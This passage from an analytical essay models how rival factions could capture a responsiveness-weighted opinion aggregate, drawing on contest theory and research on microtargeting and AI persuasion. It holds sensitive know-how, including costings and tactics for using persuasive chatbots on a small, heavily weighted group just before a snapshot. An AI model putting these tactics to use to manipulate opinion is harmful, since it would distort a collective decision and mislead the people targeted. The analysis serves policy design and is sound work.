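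Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, introduced and solved an easier version, the General Lotto game, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the result in a convenient form. If the stronger side has budget X and the weaker side has budget Y, then

stronger side's share = 1 − Y / (2X)

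With three times B's resources, A wins 83% of the contestable weight. The formula contains no weights, and Paarporn and Marden stress that neither the number of contests nor their individual values affects how A and B divide the total.

To check this answer, suppose A chooses its spending on each person at random, with every amount from zero to six equally likely, so that it spends three on average. If B spends y on someone, it wins that person with probability y/6. B has one unit per person on average, so it can't expect to win more than a sixth of the people however it divides its money. B can guarantee that sixth by spending nothing on each person with probability two-thirds and otherwise choosing at random from zero to six as A does. So the poorer faction gives up on most of the open people and fights hard for a few, who could get a great deal of attention from both sides.

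The strict version, in which neither side may ever exceed its budget, gives the same answer here. According to Paarporn and Marden, the two versions give the same result for equally valued contests whenever the weaker side's budget is at least 2/n of the stronger side's, where n is the number of contests. With twenty open people, the threshold is a tenth, and B's budget is a third of A's.

The table compares the aggregate under each kind of contest.

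| Contest over the open people | A's share of the contestable weight | Aggregate with equal weights | Aggregate with weights of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources, any of these contests | 50% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 3 to 1, stronger diminishing returns (γ = ½) | 63% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 3 to 1, proportional contest | 75% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 1, General Lotto | 83% | 0.49 | 0.64 |

In the Lotto game, even the smallest lead wins a person outright, but the budget as a whole still has diminishing returns. If A doubled its resources from three to six times B's, its share would rise only from 83% to 92%, compared with a rise from 75% to 86% in the proportional contest.

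Secrecy also has some value in these games. Paarporn and Marden describe a version in which one side publicly commits part of its budget early, and they find that each unit committed this way is worth less than a unit held back. If A committed everything in advance, it would win only 67% of the contestable weight instead of 83%. Factions that know the snapshot date would have reason to hide their plans and hold back their money until shortly before it.

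### Which contest is persuasion like?

These models were first used for sweets and soldiers, so it isn't obvious that they describe people weighing up arguments. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) tries to derive them from how an audience, in this case a court, reasons. A plaintiff and a defendant spend money to find evidence, and the court updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The court judges the evidence by the ratio between what the two sides produce.

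In one version, the truth makes it easier for the side that is right to find evidence. Applied to person i and faction A, the result is

odds for A = prior odds × truth odds × f(x) / f(y)

The prior odds are what the person thought beforehand, the truth odds are how much more evidence the same spending produces for A's side than for B's, and f describes how spending turns into evidence. If both odds are even and f(x) = x, this is the proportional contest. If f has diminishing returns, it gives something like the contest with γ below 1.

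This lets us separate the effect of resources from that of merit. Suppose the open people start undecided, f(x) = x, and B has the better case, so that a dollar spent on finding evidence produces one and a half times as much for B as for A. With equal spending, A wins 40% of the contestable weight. The aggregate is 0.40 with or without the weighting, because 40% of the settled people also happen to support A. If A has three times B's resources, the odds become 2 to 1 in its favour. The aggregate then rises to 0.45 with equal weights and to 0.55 with weights of 5, so A's extra resources push the worse case above half only under the weighted rule.

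But the weighting also multiplies the advantage of having the better case. If A's case were better by the same margin and the factions had equal resources, A would win 60% of the contestable weight, and the aggregate would be 0.44 with equal weights and 0.51 with weights of 5. The rule gives more influence to whatever decides what open people think, so it does what its designers wanted if that is mainly the quality of the arguments, but makes capture easier if it is mainly how much each faction can spend.

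Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the audience takes evidence at face value and doesn't ask who paid for it or what they left out. They defend this as a fair approximation for juries and many other audiences, and acknowledge that the side with more money can then mislead the court. People with high responsiveness weights might be better at taking the source of an argument into account, especially if the test included some one-sided evidence.

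In this model, whether the contest is proportional or the higher spender wins outright seems to depend on how precisely the two sides know the court's prior beliefs. Suppose the court has to choose one side and does so once its belief passes some threshold. If both sides know exactly what the court believed beforehand, they can calculate who will win, and the side with sufficiently stronger evidence is certain to win. If they have only a vague idea, their chances depend smoothly on the ratio of evidence, as in the proportional contest. A faction that learns more about individual people may therefore move the contest from the third row of the table toward the fourth. That helps whichever faction has more money, even if both learn the same things.

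### When both sides run out of things to find

Skaperdas and Vaidya also derive a different kind of contest, in which each side either finds one useful piece of evidence or finds nothing. Money raises the probability of finding it. In the simplest case,

A's chance = ½ + (α / 2) × [h(x) − h(y)]

where h is the probability of finding the evidence and α measures how strongly the audience responds to it. What counts now is the *difference* between the two sides and not the ratio.

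Suppose α is 0.8 and h(x) = x / (1 + x), so that spending one unit on a person gives a 50% chance of finding the evidence and spending three gives 75%. If A spends three units and B spends one, A wins 60% of the contestable weight, and the weighted aggregate is 0.51. If both factions become ten times richer, A has a 97% chance of finding its evidence and B has a 91% chance. A then wins only 52%, and the aggregate falls to 0.47, just above the 0.46 that equal resources would give. In a proportional contest, the same increase would change nothing, because the ratio would still be three to one.

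So it matters a great deal whether persuasion depends on ratios or on differences. If there are only so many arguments worth hearing, and both factions can afford to find and deliver all of them, the richer one gains little from its extra money. This seems quite plausible for a narrow factual question that people have time to consider. It is less plausible if repetition, personal attention and well-timed reminders also change people's minds, since a faction can always buy more of those. In either case the weighting multiplies the remaining advantage by 2.78, but the result is still small if that advantage is close to zero.

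The poorer side may also be harder to deter in this kind of contest. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, find that with one of the two functions they study, a side's best level of spending doesn't depend on what its rival spends. In that case, a rich faction couldn't make B give up just by announcing an enormous campaign.

### How much would factions spend?

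A faction that sees more to gain would probably raise more money rather than work with a fixed budget. Dziubiński and colleagues let the players decide how much effort to make, at a constant cost per unit. When effort in one contest has no effect on the others, A's odds of winning each contest are B's unit cost divided by A's, raised to the power γ. If A can produce persuasion at a third of B's cost and γ is 1, A wins 75% of the contestable weight, the same share it would win with three times B's budget.

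The total effort is what changes. In the same model, with γ = 1, each side's spending on a contest is

spending = p × (1 − p) × value of the prize

where p is A's chance of winning. Both sides spend the same amount of money, though A gets three times as much persuasion for it. Suppose moving the aggregate all the way from 0 to 1 would be worth $100 million to either faction. With equal weights, the open people are together worth a fifth of that, and each faction spends $3.75 million trying to win them. With weights of 5 they are worth $55.6 million, and each faction spends $10.4 million. The weighting nearly triples the money that goes into persuading the same twenty people, and A's share of them stays at 75%.

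Spending is also highest when the two sides are evenly matched, since p × (1 − p) is largest at one half. If B could persuade people as cheaply as A, each faction would spend $13.9 million under the weighted rule and expect to win half of the contestable weight. Equal resources would remove A's advantage but wouldn't reduce spending, and the open people would hear more arguments than in an unequal contest.

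The main novelty in Dziubiński and colleagues' paper is that effort can spill over from one contest to another, as when an advertisement meant for one person also reaches their neighbour. If spillovers work the same way for both sides, they cancel, and the odds still depend only on costs. But better connections among the open people can make up for B's higher costs. The weighting would then favour a well-connected faction just as it favours a rich one.

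### If a majority of the weight decides

A resource advantage can matter much more if A's position wins only when it holds more than half of the weight. With weights of 5, A needs twelve of the twenty open people, as before, but with equal weights it needs nineteen.

Suppose A has three times B's resources, both factions spread them evenly over the open people, and each person independently goes to A with a probability of 75%. A then has a 2% chance of winning under equal weights and a 96% chance under the responsiveness weights. With the responsiveness weights but equal resources, A's chance would be only 25%. So under a majority rule, extra resources turn A's likely defeat into an almost certain victory, but only because the weighting has lowered the share of open people A needs to win. Diminishing returns help B here too. At γ = ½, A would win each open person with a probability of 63%,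 which would make the overall result uncertain again.

Under a majority rule, factions would not necessarily spend in proportion to weight. Duffy and Matros look at a contest over five prizes, one worth 3 and four worth 1 each. If the prizes are people and their values are weights, the first person holds 43% of the total weight. A faction that wins that person needs only one of the others for a majority, while a faction that loses that person needs all four. When two equally rich factions care only about winning a majority, each spends 64% of its budget on the first person.

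## Can factions find the people who are movable and heavily weighted?

The calculations so far assume that some people are reliably easier to persuade than others and that factions can identify them. The evidence for both assumptions is weaker than the hundred-person example suggests. A single argument seems to move most groups of people by similar amounts, and election campaigns have looked hard for persuadable voters and mostly failed to find them. But a faction trying to influence an aggregate weighted by responsiveness could succeed with less information than a campaign needs, and whoever runs the rule might publish that information.

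### Do some people move further than others?

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that different groups respond to persuasion in much the same way. He draws on many randomised experiments that showed some people an op-ed, a video or a summary of a scientific finding. A message typically shifted opinion about five percentage points in the direction it argued for. Republicans and Democrats, young and old, and more and less educated people all moved the same way by similar amounts, even when they started far apart. No group in any of his experiments moved in the opposite direction. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects whichever party the viewer supported.

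Coppock accepts that the same argument can move different groups by different amounts. It might move Democrats by three points and Republicans by five, and a large enough experiment would detect the difference, but he thinks such gaps rarely matter politically. His claim covers only facts and arguments. Telling people which party supports a bill can push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions.

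If everyone is about equally persuadable, the covariance between weight and persuadability is close to zero, and the weighting makes almost no difference to a faction that reaches everybody. But groups can shift by the same amount even if the individuals in them differ a lot. Suppose a fifth of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans move 25 points, and nobody else moves. Both parties then shift by five points on average. An experiment can't easily rule this out, because each person either reads the op-ed or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the same person would have thought otherwise. Coppock also compares people by traits such as party, age and education, none of which measures how well someone responds to reasons.

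One of his examples does suggest that people who know a subject well are harder to move. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested op-eds on people recruited online and on policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. An op-ed by Senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax moved Republicans in the online sample by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale, and Democrats by 0.54. Among the professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29, roughly half as much. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain some of the gap.

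If a responsiveness test gave twenty people five times the weight of the other eighty, and those twenty moved half as far, a campaign that reached everyone would have a fifth less effect than it would without the weighting. It isn't clear that the professionals would deserve the extra weight, though. Many of them had probably heard the case for a flat tax before, so they may be unmoved for the same reason as Carla.

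### Careful thinkers and confident people

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a trait closer to reasons-responsiveness. Participants answered thirty questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, and then received advice on five of them, usually in a conversation with an AI assistant. The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to argue for, right or wrong. In the first three experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire meant to measure how easily they could be persuaded.

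Of the ten subscales, only need for cognition, the tendency to engage in effortful thinking, held up as a predictor. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the assistant's answer, and their confidence shifted 3.6 points less. After correction for the number of traits tested, the result for confidence was clearly significant, but the one for answers narrowly missed the usual threshold.

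If the test favours careful thinkers, this gives a small negative covariance. Suppose the weight of 5 goes to the 20% of people with the highest need for cognition, and the assistant persuades about 70% of those who initially disagree with it, roughly the rate in these experiments. If need for cognition follows a bell curve, the weighting reduces the assistant's overall effect by only about 3%.

The result also pools assistants that argued for right answers with assistants that argued for wrong ones, so we can't tell whether careful thinkers were better at spotting bad arguments, as Ana was, or just harder to persuade. Giving them more weight would mainly hurt factions with a weak case if they resist bad arguments in particular, but it would slow down every faction if they resist all arguments.

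Participants who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting persuasion, although they started with more correct answers. Confidence mattered more, at least for people who were right. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI assistant talked 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% confident in, but only 60% of people out of one they were 90% confident in. For people who started out wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that rewards people for changing their minds would therefore tend to reward low confidence. That would make the covariance positive and take weight away from people who were confident because they knew the answer.

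Political arguments show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) asked people for their views on topics like abortion and the death penalty before and after reading short arguments. People who started near the middle moved nearly a fifth further than those who started near either extreme. If twenty near-neutral people had a weight of 5, the weighting would increase a campaign's effect by about 6%. Personality also affected which arguments worked. For example, conscientious people were more easily moved by emotional exchanges taken from an online forum. So how easy someone is to persuade may depend on the kind of argument used.

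All of these effects are much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where open people were five times as persuadable as settled ones and the weighting raised a campaign's effect by 79%. But the studies sorted people by profession, personality or starting opinion, whereas a badly designed responsiveness test would sort them by something much closer to persuadability. The size of the covariance would then depend on whether people who change their minds about the test questions also do so about the contested one. The best hint is that, within each of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the susceptibility questionnaire was only weakly and inconsistently related to who changed their answer, which suggests this would be hard to predict.

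### Campaigns' search for persuadable voters

Even if some people are much more persuadable than others, a faction still has to find them. According to *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders* (Hersh, 2015), public records in some American states show campaigns who their likely supporters are, but almost nothing in public, commercial or party records shows who is open to persuasion. Political psychologists associate persuadability with things like how much a person knows about politics and whether their opinions on different issues pull them toward different parties. Surveys can measure these, but campaigns don't have survey answers for most voters.

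In a 2015 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Voters, Algorithms, and Persuasion*, Hersh added that party, age, gender and neighbourhood don't really predict persuadability either. It is also hard for campaigns to tell whether a doorstep conversation worked, because they can look up whether someone voted but not whom they voted for. Better data and models may have made persuadability easier to predict since 2015, but campaigns would still be unable to look up people's choices.

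Field experiments suggest how little campaigns persuade voters when they can't identify the movable ones. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones, run with a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. This is not because rival campaigns cancelled each other out. Individual voters were chosen at random for contact, so an opponent would not have known whom to approach in response.

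These results are compatible with Coppock's five points because the two kinds of study measure different things. Coppock's participants read a message and usually gave their opinion of a policy straight afterwards, and he estimates that only a third to a half of the effect was left after ten days. Voters in a general election have a party label to guide them and have already heard most of the arguments. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. A contest over an AI's goals might look more like a ballot measure at first, and more like a general election once the parties had taken sides. Persuasion would then have less effect on everyone, whatever their weight.

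Campaigns can sometimes find groups of persuadable voters by running experiments. The canvassing organisation tested its messages early in several states, looked for subgroups that responded, and then moved its resources to them. Kalla and Broockman think this helped, but the subgroups were hard to predict, the method works only in some elections, and it requires a lot of money and skill. Mother Jones, summarising the paper, put the average effect of such targeted persuasion at about 1.65 percentage points within a very small group of voters.

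Theory doesn't settle whom to approach either. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) models voters who learn about their own preferences from targeted messages. It finds that, with some realistic parameters, a campaign does best to target groups that favour its opponent. In the simulations in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018), campaigns instead benefit from targeting voters who already like the candidate.

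### Does it help to tailor the message?

A faction can use personal data to decide whom to contact or what to tell each person. Political microtargeting often means tailoring the message, and the evidence suggests that knowing a little about a person helps with this about as much as knowing a lot.

The most informative test is in Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed over 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used the responses to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person, then compared strategies on another 5,000 people. Choosing the advertisement by a single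 characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using up to four characteristics added nothing further. The benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment with a different kind of campaign.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write each message live, using what participants had reported about themselves. The study covered four political issues and, according to its abstract, 8,587 people. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average and generic ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones on sanctions against China and support for NATO. Messages tailored to nine characteristics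 worked no better than messages tailored to one.

The two studies' results may differ because the tailoring was based on different data. Tappin and colleagues knew which advertisements had moved which people, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a list of characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have relied on stereotypes. They also tested only one model, which is now old, and prompted it in only one way. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they repeat that their result is better read as a lower bound on what AI tailoring can do.

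Other results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear benefit from customising them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small benefit from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. In its simulation, a typical improvement in the match would persuade another 2,490 out of every 100,000 people. That estimate is based on how persuasive people rated the advertisements, which may differ from how far their opinions moved. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of personality matching.

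So detailed profiles seem to add little to a written message or video once a faction knows one useful fact about its audience. This may not hold for conversation, where an AI system has more chances to adapt. Profiles could help more with choosing whom to contact, because with unequal weights some people count several times as much as others.

### What would a published list of weights be worth?

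Nobody has run a responsiveness-weighted rule, so this argument is inferred from the campaign evidence and the earlier arithmetic. Campaigns lack a record of how individual people respond to arguments. A responsiveness test would create one, and if the organisers published everyone's weight, factions would have a summary of that record.

The list would be useful even if Coppock is right that everyone is equally persuadable. In an ordinary election each vote counts once, so a campaign that believed this would have no reason to target one person over another. Under the weighted rule, a faction can start with the most heavily weighted people on the list, without measuring persuadability.

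Suppose a faction in the hundred-person example has twenty units of effort, enough to reach twenty people once, and average persuadability is still 0.18. Without a list, the faction picks twenty people at random, while with one it contacts the twenty people with weight 5. The table shows the expected rise in the aggregate, in percentage points.

| People with weight 5, compared with everyone else | Equal weights, no list | Unequal weights, no list | Unequal weights, published |
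|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as persuadable | 3.6 | 6.4 | 27.8 |
| Equally persuadable | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Half as persuadable | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

In the bottom row, the weighting protects the aggregate as long as the faction doesn't know who has which weight. Once the faction knows, its campaign has about one and a half times the effect it would have under equal weights. In general, people with weight 5 are the better target unless they are less than a fifth as persuadable as everyone else. The sign of the covariance therefore matters most for a faction that broadcasts to everybody. For a faction that can choose its audience, the weights usually matter more, and the differences in persuadability that researchers have found are too small to offset a fivefold difference in weight.

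If the organisers also published people's answers on the test, factions could see which arguments had moved whom. Tappin and colleagues had to collect that kind of data from 23,000 people before their targeting worked. If people's recorded views were public, or if the organisers released several provisional results before the snapshot, factions could check whether their efforts were succeeding. Public views would give them something close to an advertiser's sales figures. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company advertising on Facebook can learn whether someone bought its product, while political campaigns find it hard to get reliable information about how people voted.

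Campaigns already adapt to the data governments release. Hersh argues in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that campaigns get most of what they know about voters from public records, and that their strategies differ across the United States because states record different things. According to an article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, newly available records of who voted in past elections have helped widen the gap between the shares of rich and poor Americans who hear from a party or campaign. A public list of weights could have a similar effect. Factions would spend their time on people near the top, while people near the bottom might hear few arguments and so have fewer chances to show that they respond to good ones.

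There are still reasons to publish the weights. People would want to know how much they count and to check that the organisers had scored them fairly, and outsiders could not verify the aggregate without the weights. A public list would also help factions with poor data avoid wasting effort on settled people, as B did in the earlier example, but it would not offset a difference in money between factions.

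Keeping the list secret would hide it better from some factions than from others. If the test were public, a faction could pay a few thousand people to take it, then use their scores to train a model that predicts other people's scores from data it can buy. Hersh's findings suggest the model would be inaccurate, because the data campaigns can buy poorly predicts who is persuadable. The model might still beat choosing people at random, and only a faction with a good deal of money could afford to build it.

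## How does AI persuasion change the contest?

An AI chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, so a faction no longer needs a canvasser for every conversation. In text conversations, the best recent models also change more minds than expert humans do. But most of the effect fades within months, and few people will chat with a campaign's bot unless somebody pays them. Those limits would matter less to a faction that only had to reach a small, heavily weighted group and knew when the rule would record everyone's views.

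None of the experiments on AI persuasion involved a weighted aggregate, so the arithmetic with weights is new.

### AI against expert persuaders

Older models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied a good deal between studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

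Newer models have become more persuasive than humans. The most thorough test is by a team mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

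The human persuaders included random members of the public, 87 of the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with the control group, random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

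Coaching did little to help the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts and wrote longer messages, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, and none was above the AI average.

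Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3%.

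Conversations with AI now also persuade people more than advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. A campaign video raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. For an argument against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 and 13.6, but the 5.9 comes from the earlier study, adjusted to fit the new sample.

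People are harder to persuade about well-known candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by only two or three points out of 100. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points. Kalla and Broockman found a similar contrast for canvassing.

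In the hundred-person example, a faction that uses AI instead of debaters gains 4.6 more points with each person it talks to. If it has one conversation with each of the twenty open people, the switch to AI adds 0.9 points to the aggregate under equal weights and 2.6 points if open people have a weight of 5.

This assumes that heavily weighted people react like the average participant. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 49 subgroups, defined by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them. The lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so a well-informed audience would reduce AI's advantage but probably not remove it. The lead was larger among people who started out more opposed. Of those who initially disagreed with the proposal,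 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### The number of claims

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The AI systems replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Participants also thought the limited AI made weaker arguments and taught them less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as far.

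Longer messages leave room for more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference. The correlation was only 0.05 between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

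This is a problem for a rule that gives extra weight to people who respond to reasons, because if the test consists of conversations like these, people who change their minds may be responding to the sheer number of claims. True positions may still have an advantage in such a contest, but these audiences did little to enforce accuracy.

The evidence that claims do the persuading is not conclusive. Slowing the AI down changed its message length, speed and number of claims all at once, and the close fit comes from only thirteen groups. Chen and colleagues found that an instruction to use facts and evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had no association with larger changes of opinion. Urging people to do something, such as call their state representative, had a strong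 one. (They rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims, so the two results may not conflict as much as they seem to.)

### What makes a model more persuasive

Detailed personal profiles don't seem to be more useful in conversation than in a written message, a question the evidence on targeting had left open. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, made it 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

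Larger gains came from how developers trained and instructed the models. Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most effective instruction, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence, made it 27% more persuasive than simply asking it to be persuasive. Bigger models were also more persuasive, but ten times the computing power added only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

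A small faction could copy some of this. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

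Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A model told to make facts up was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

Training a persuasive model takes a record of which arguments changed people's minds, and such records are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments in-house, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train such a model. People's answers on a responsiveness test would be another such record.

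### How quickly the effects fade

The first three rows of the table show that a third to a bit more than half of an AI conversation's effect remains after about a month. Very little remains after most of a year.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on British policies | One month | 36% to 42% |
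| Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models on British policies | Five to ten months | 14% |

The last row comes from a September 2026 follow-up with 2,782 people. Half of them had had their conversation at least ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

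If the rule takes a single snapshot of people's opinions, the timing of a conversation can matter more than whether an AI or a human holds it. On these figures, an AI conversation just before the snapshot would have about seven times the effect of one ten months earlier. Even human debaters talking to people in the final week would have much more effect than an AI that had talked to them the year before. That gives factions another reason to save their effort for the end. The aggregate would then permanently include opinions that many people would have moved away from within a year.

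A faction could instead keep talking to the same people. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations persuade them further or only restore persuasion that has faded.

### Opinions and actions

An aggregate of opinions might still depend on people's actions, because they may have to register, take the responsiveness test or report their views. AI can influence actions too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used conversations with AI models to try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

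The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. But the strategy of giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It increased signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

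Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If taking part in the aggregation requires effort, a faction might therefore use one chatbot to argue with open-minded opponents and another to get its own supporters to register.

### The cost of a changed mind

Chen and colleagues estimated that it costs $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with about $100 using campaign video. Running the model costs about five cents per conversation, and most of the money goes toward getting someone to talk to it.

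Researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk with a persuasive AI. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 for each person who wrote at least one message. Offering a $1 gift card reduced this to $2.64, because many more people accepted. On Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, a conversation cost $2.39. In the researchers' earlier experiment, about 5% of people still held the new opinion a month later. At that rate, the cost per voter persuaded would be about $74 with advertisements alone, $53 with the gift card and $48 on Prolific.

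The comparison with video is shaky. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that a video keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of twelve experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of video to about $7 per voter, far cheaper than the chatbot.

They also doubt that chatbots could reach enough people to matter in a national election. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain roughly 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a gift card, only 73 wrote two or more messages. If half of all American adults saw it, the campaign might gain 57,000 votes.

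Few of these problems apply to a small audience. Suppose the hundred-person example is scaled up a thousand times, to include 20,000 open people with a weight of 5 each. Prolific has more than five times that many people. At $2.39 each, a faction could talk to all 20,000 for $47,800.

It could also afford to pay them much more. Suppose, as before, that moving the aggregate from 0 to 1 is worth $100 million to the faction. One AI conversation moves an open person by 12.9 points, so just before the snapshot it is worth $358 to the faction, compared with $129 if everyone had equal weight. Far more people would accept $100 for a quarter of an hour than would accept a $1 gift card. But the faction would have to wait, because ten months before the snapshot the same conversation would be worth only $53, and paying $100 for it would lose money.

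Human persuaders also become affordable when the audience is small. A debater paid £30 an hour costs £7 for a typical 14-minute conversation, so reaching all 20,000 people would cost about £140,000. AI's low cost is a big advantage for a campaign that has to reach millions, but with this few people its main advantage would be the extra 4.6 points per conversation. Humans might make up some of that difference if they were friends or respected colleagues of the people they were persuading, since those in the experiments were all strangers who could communicate only in text.

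### Refusals and warnings

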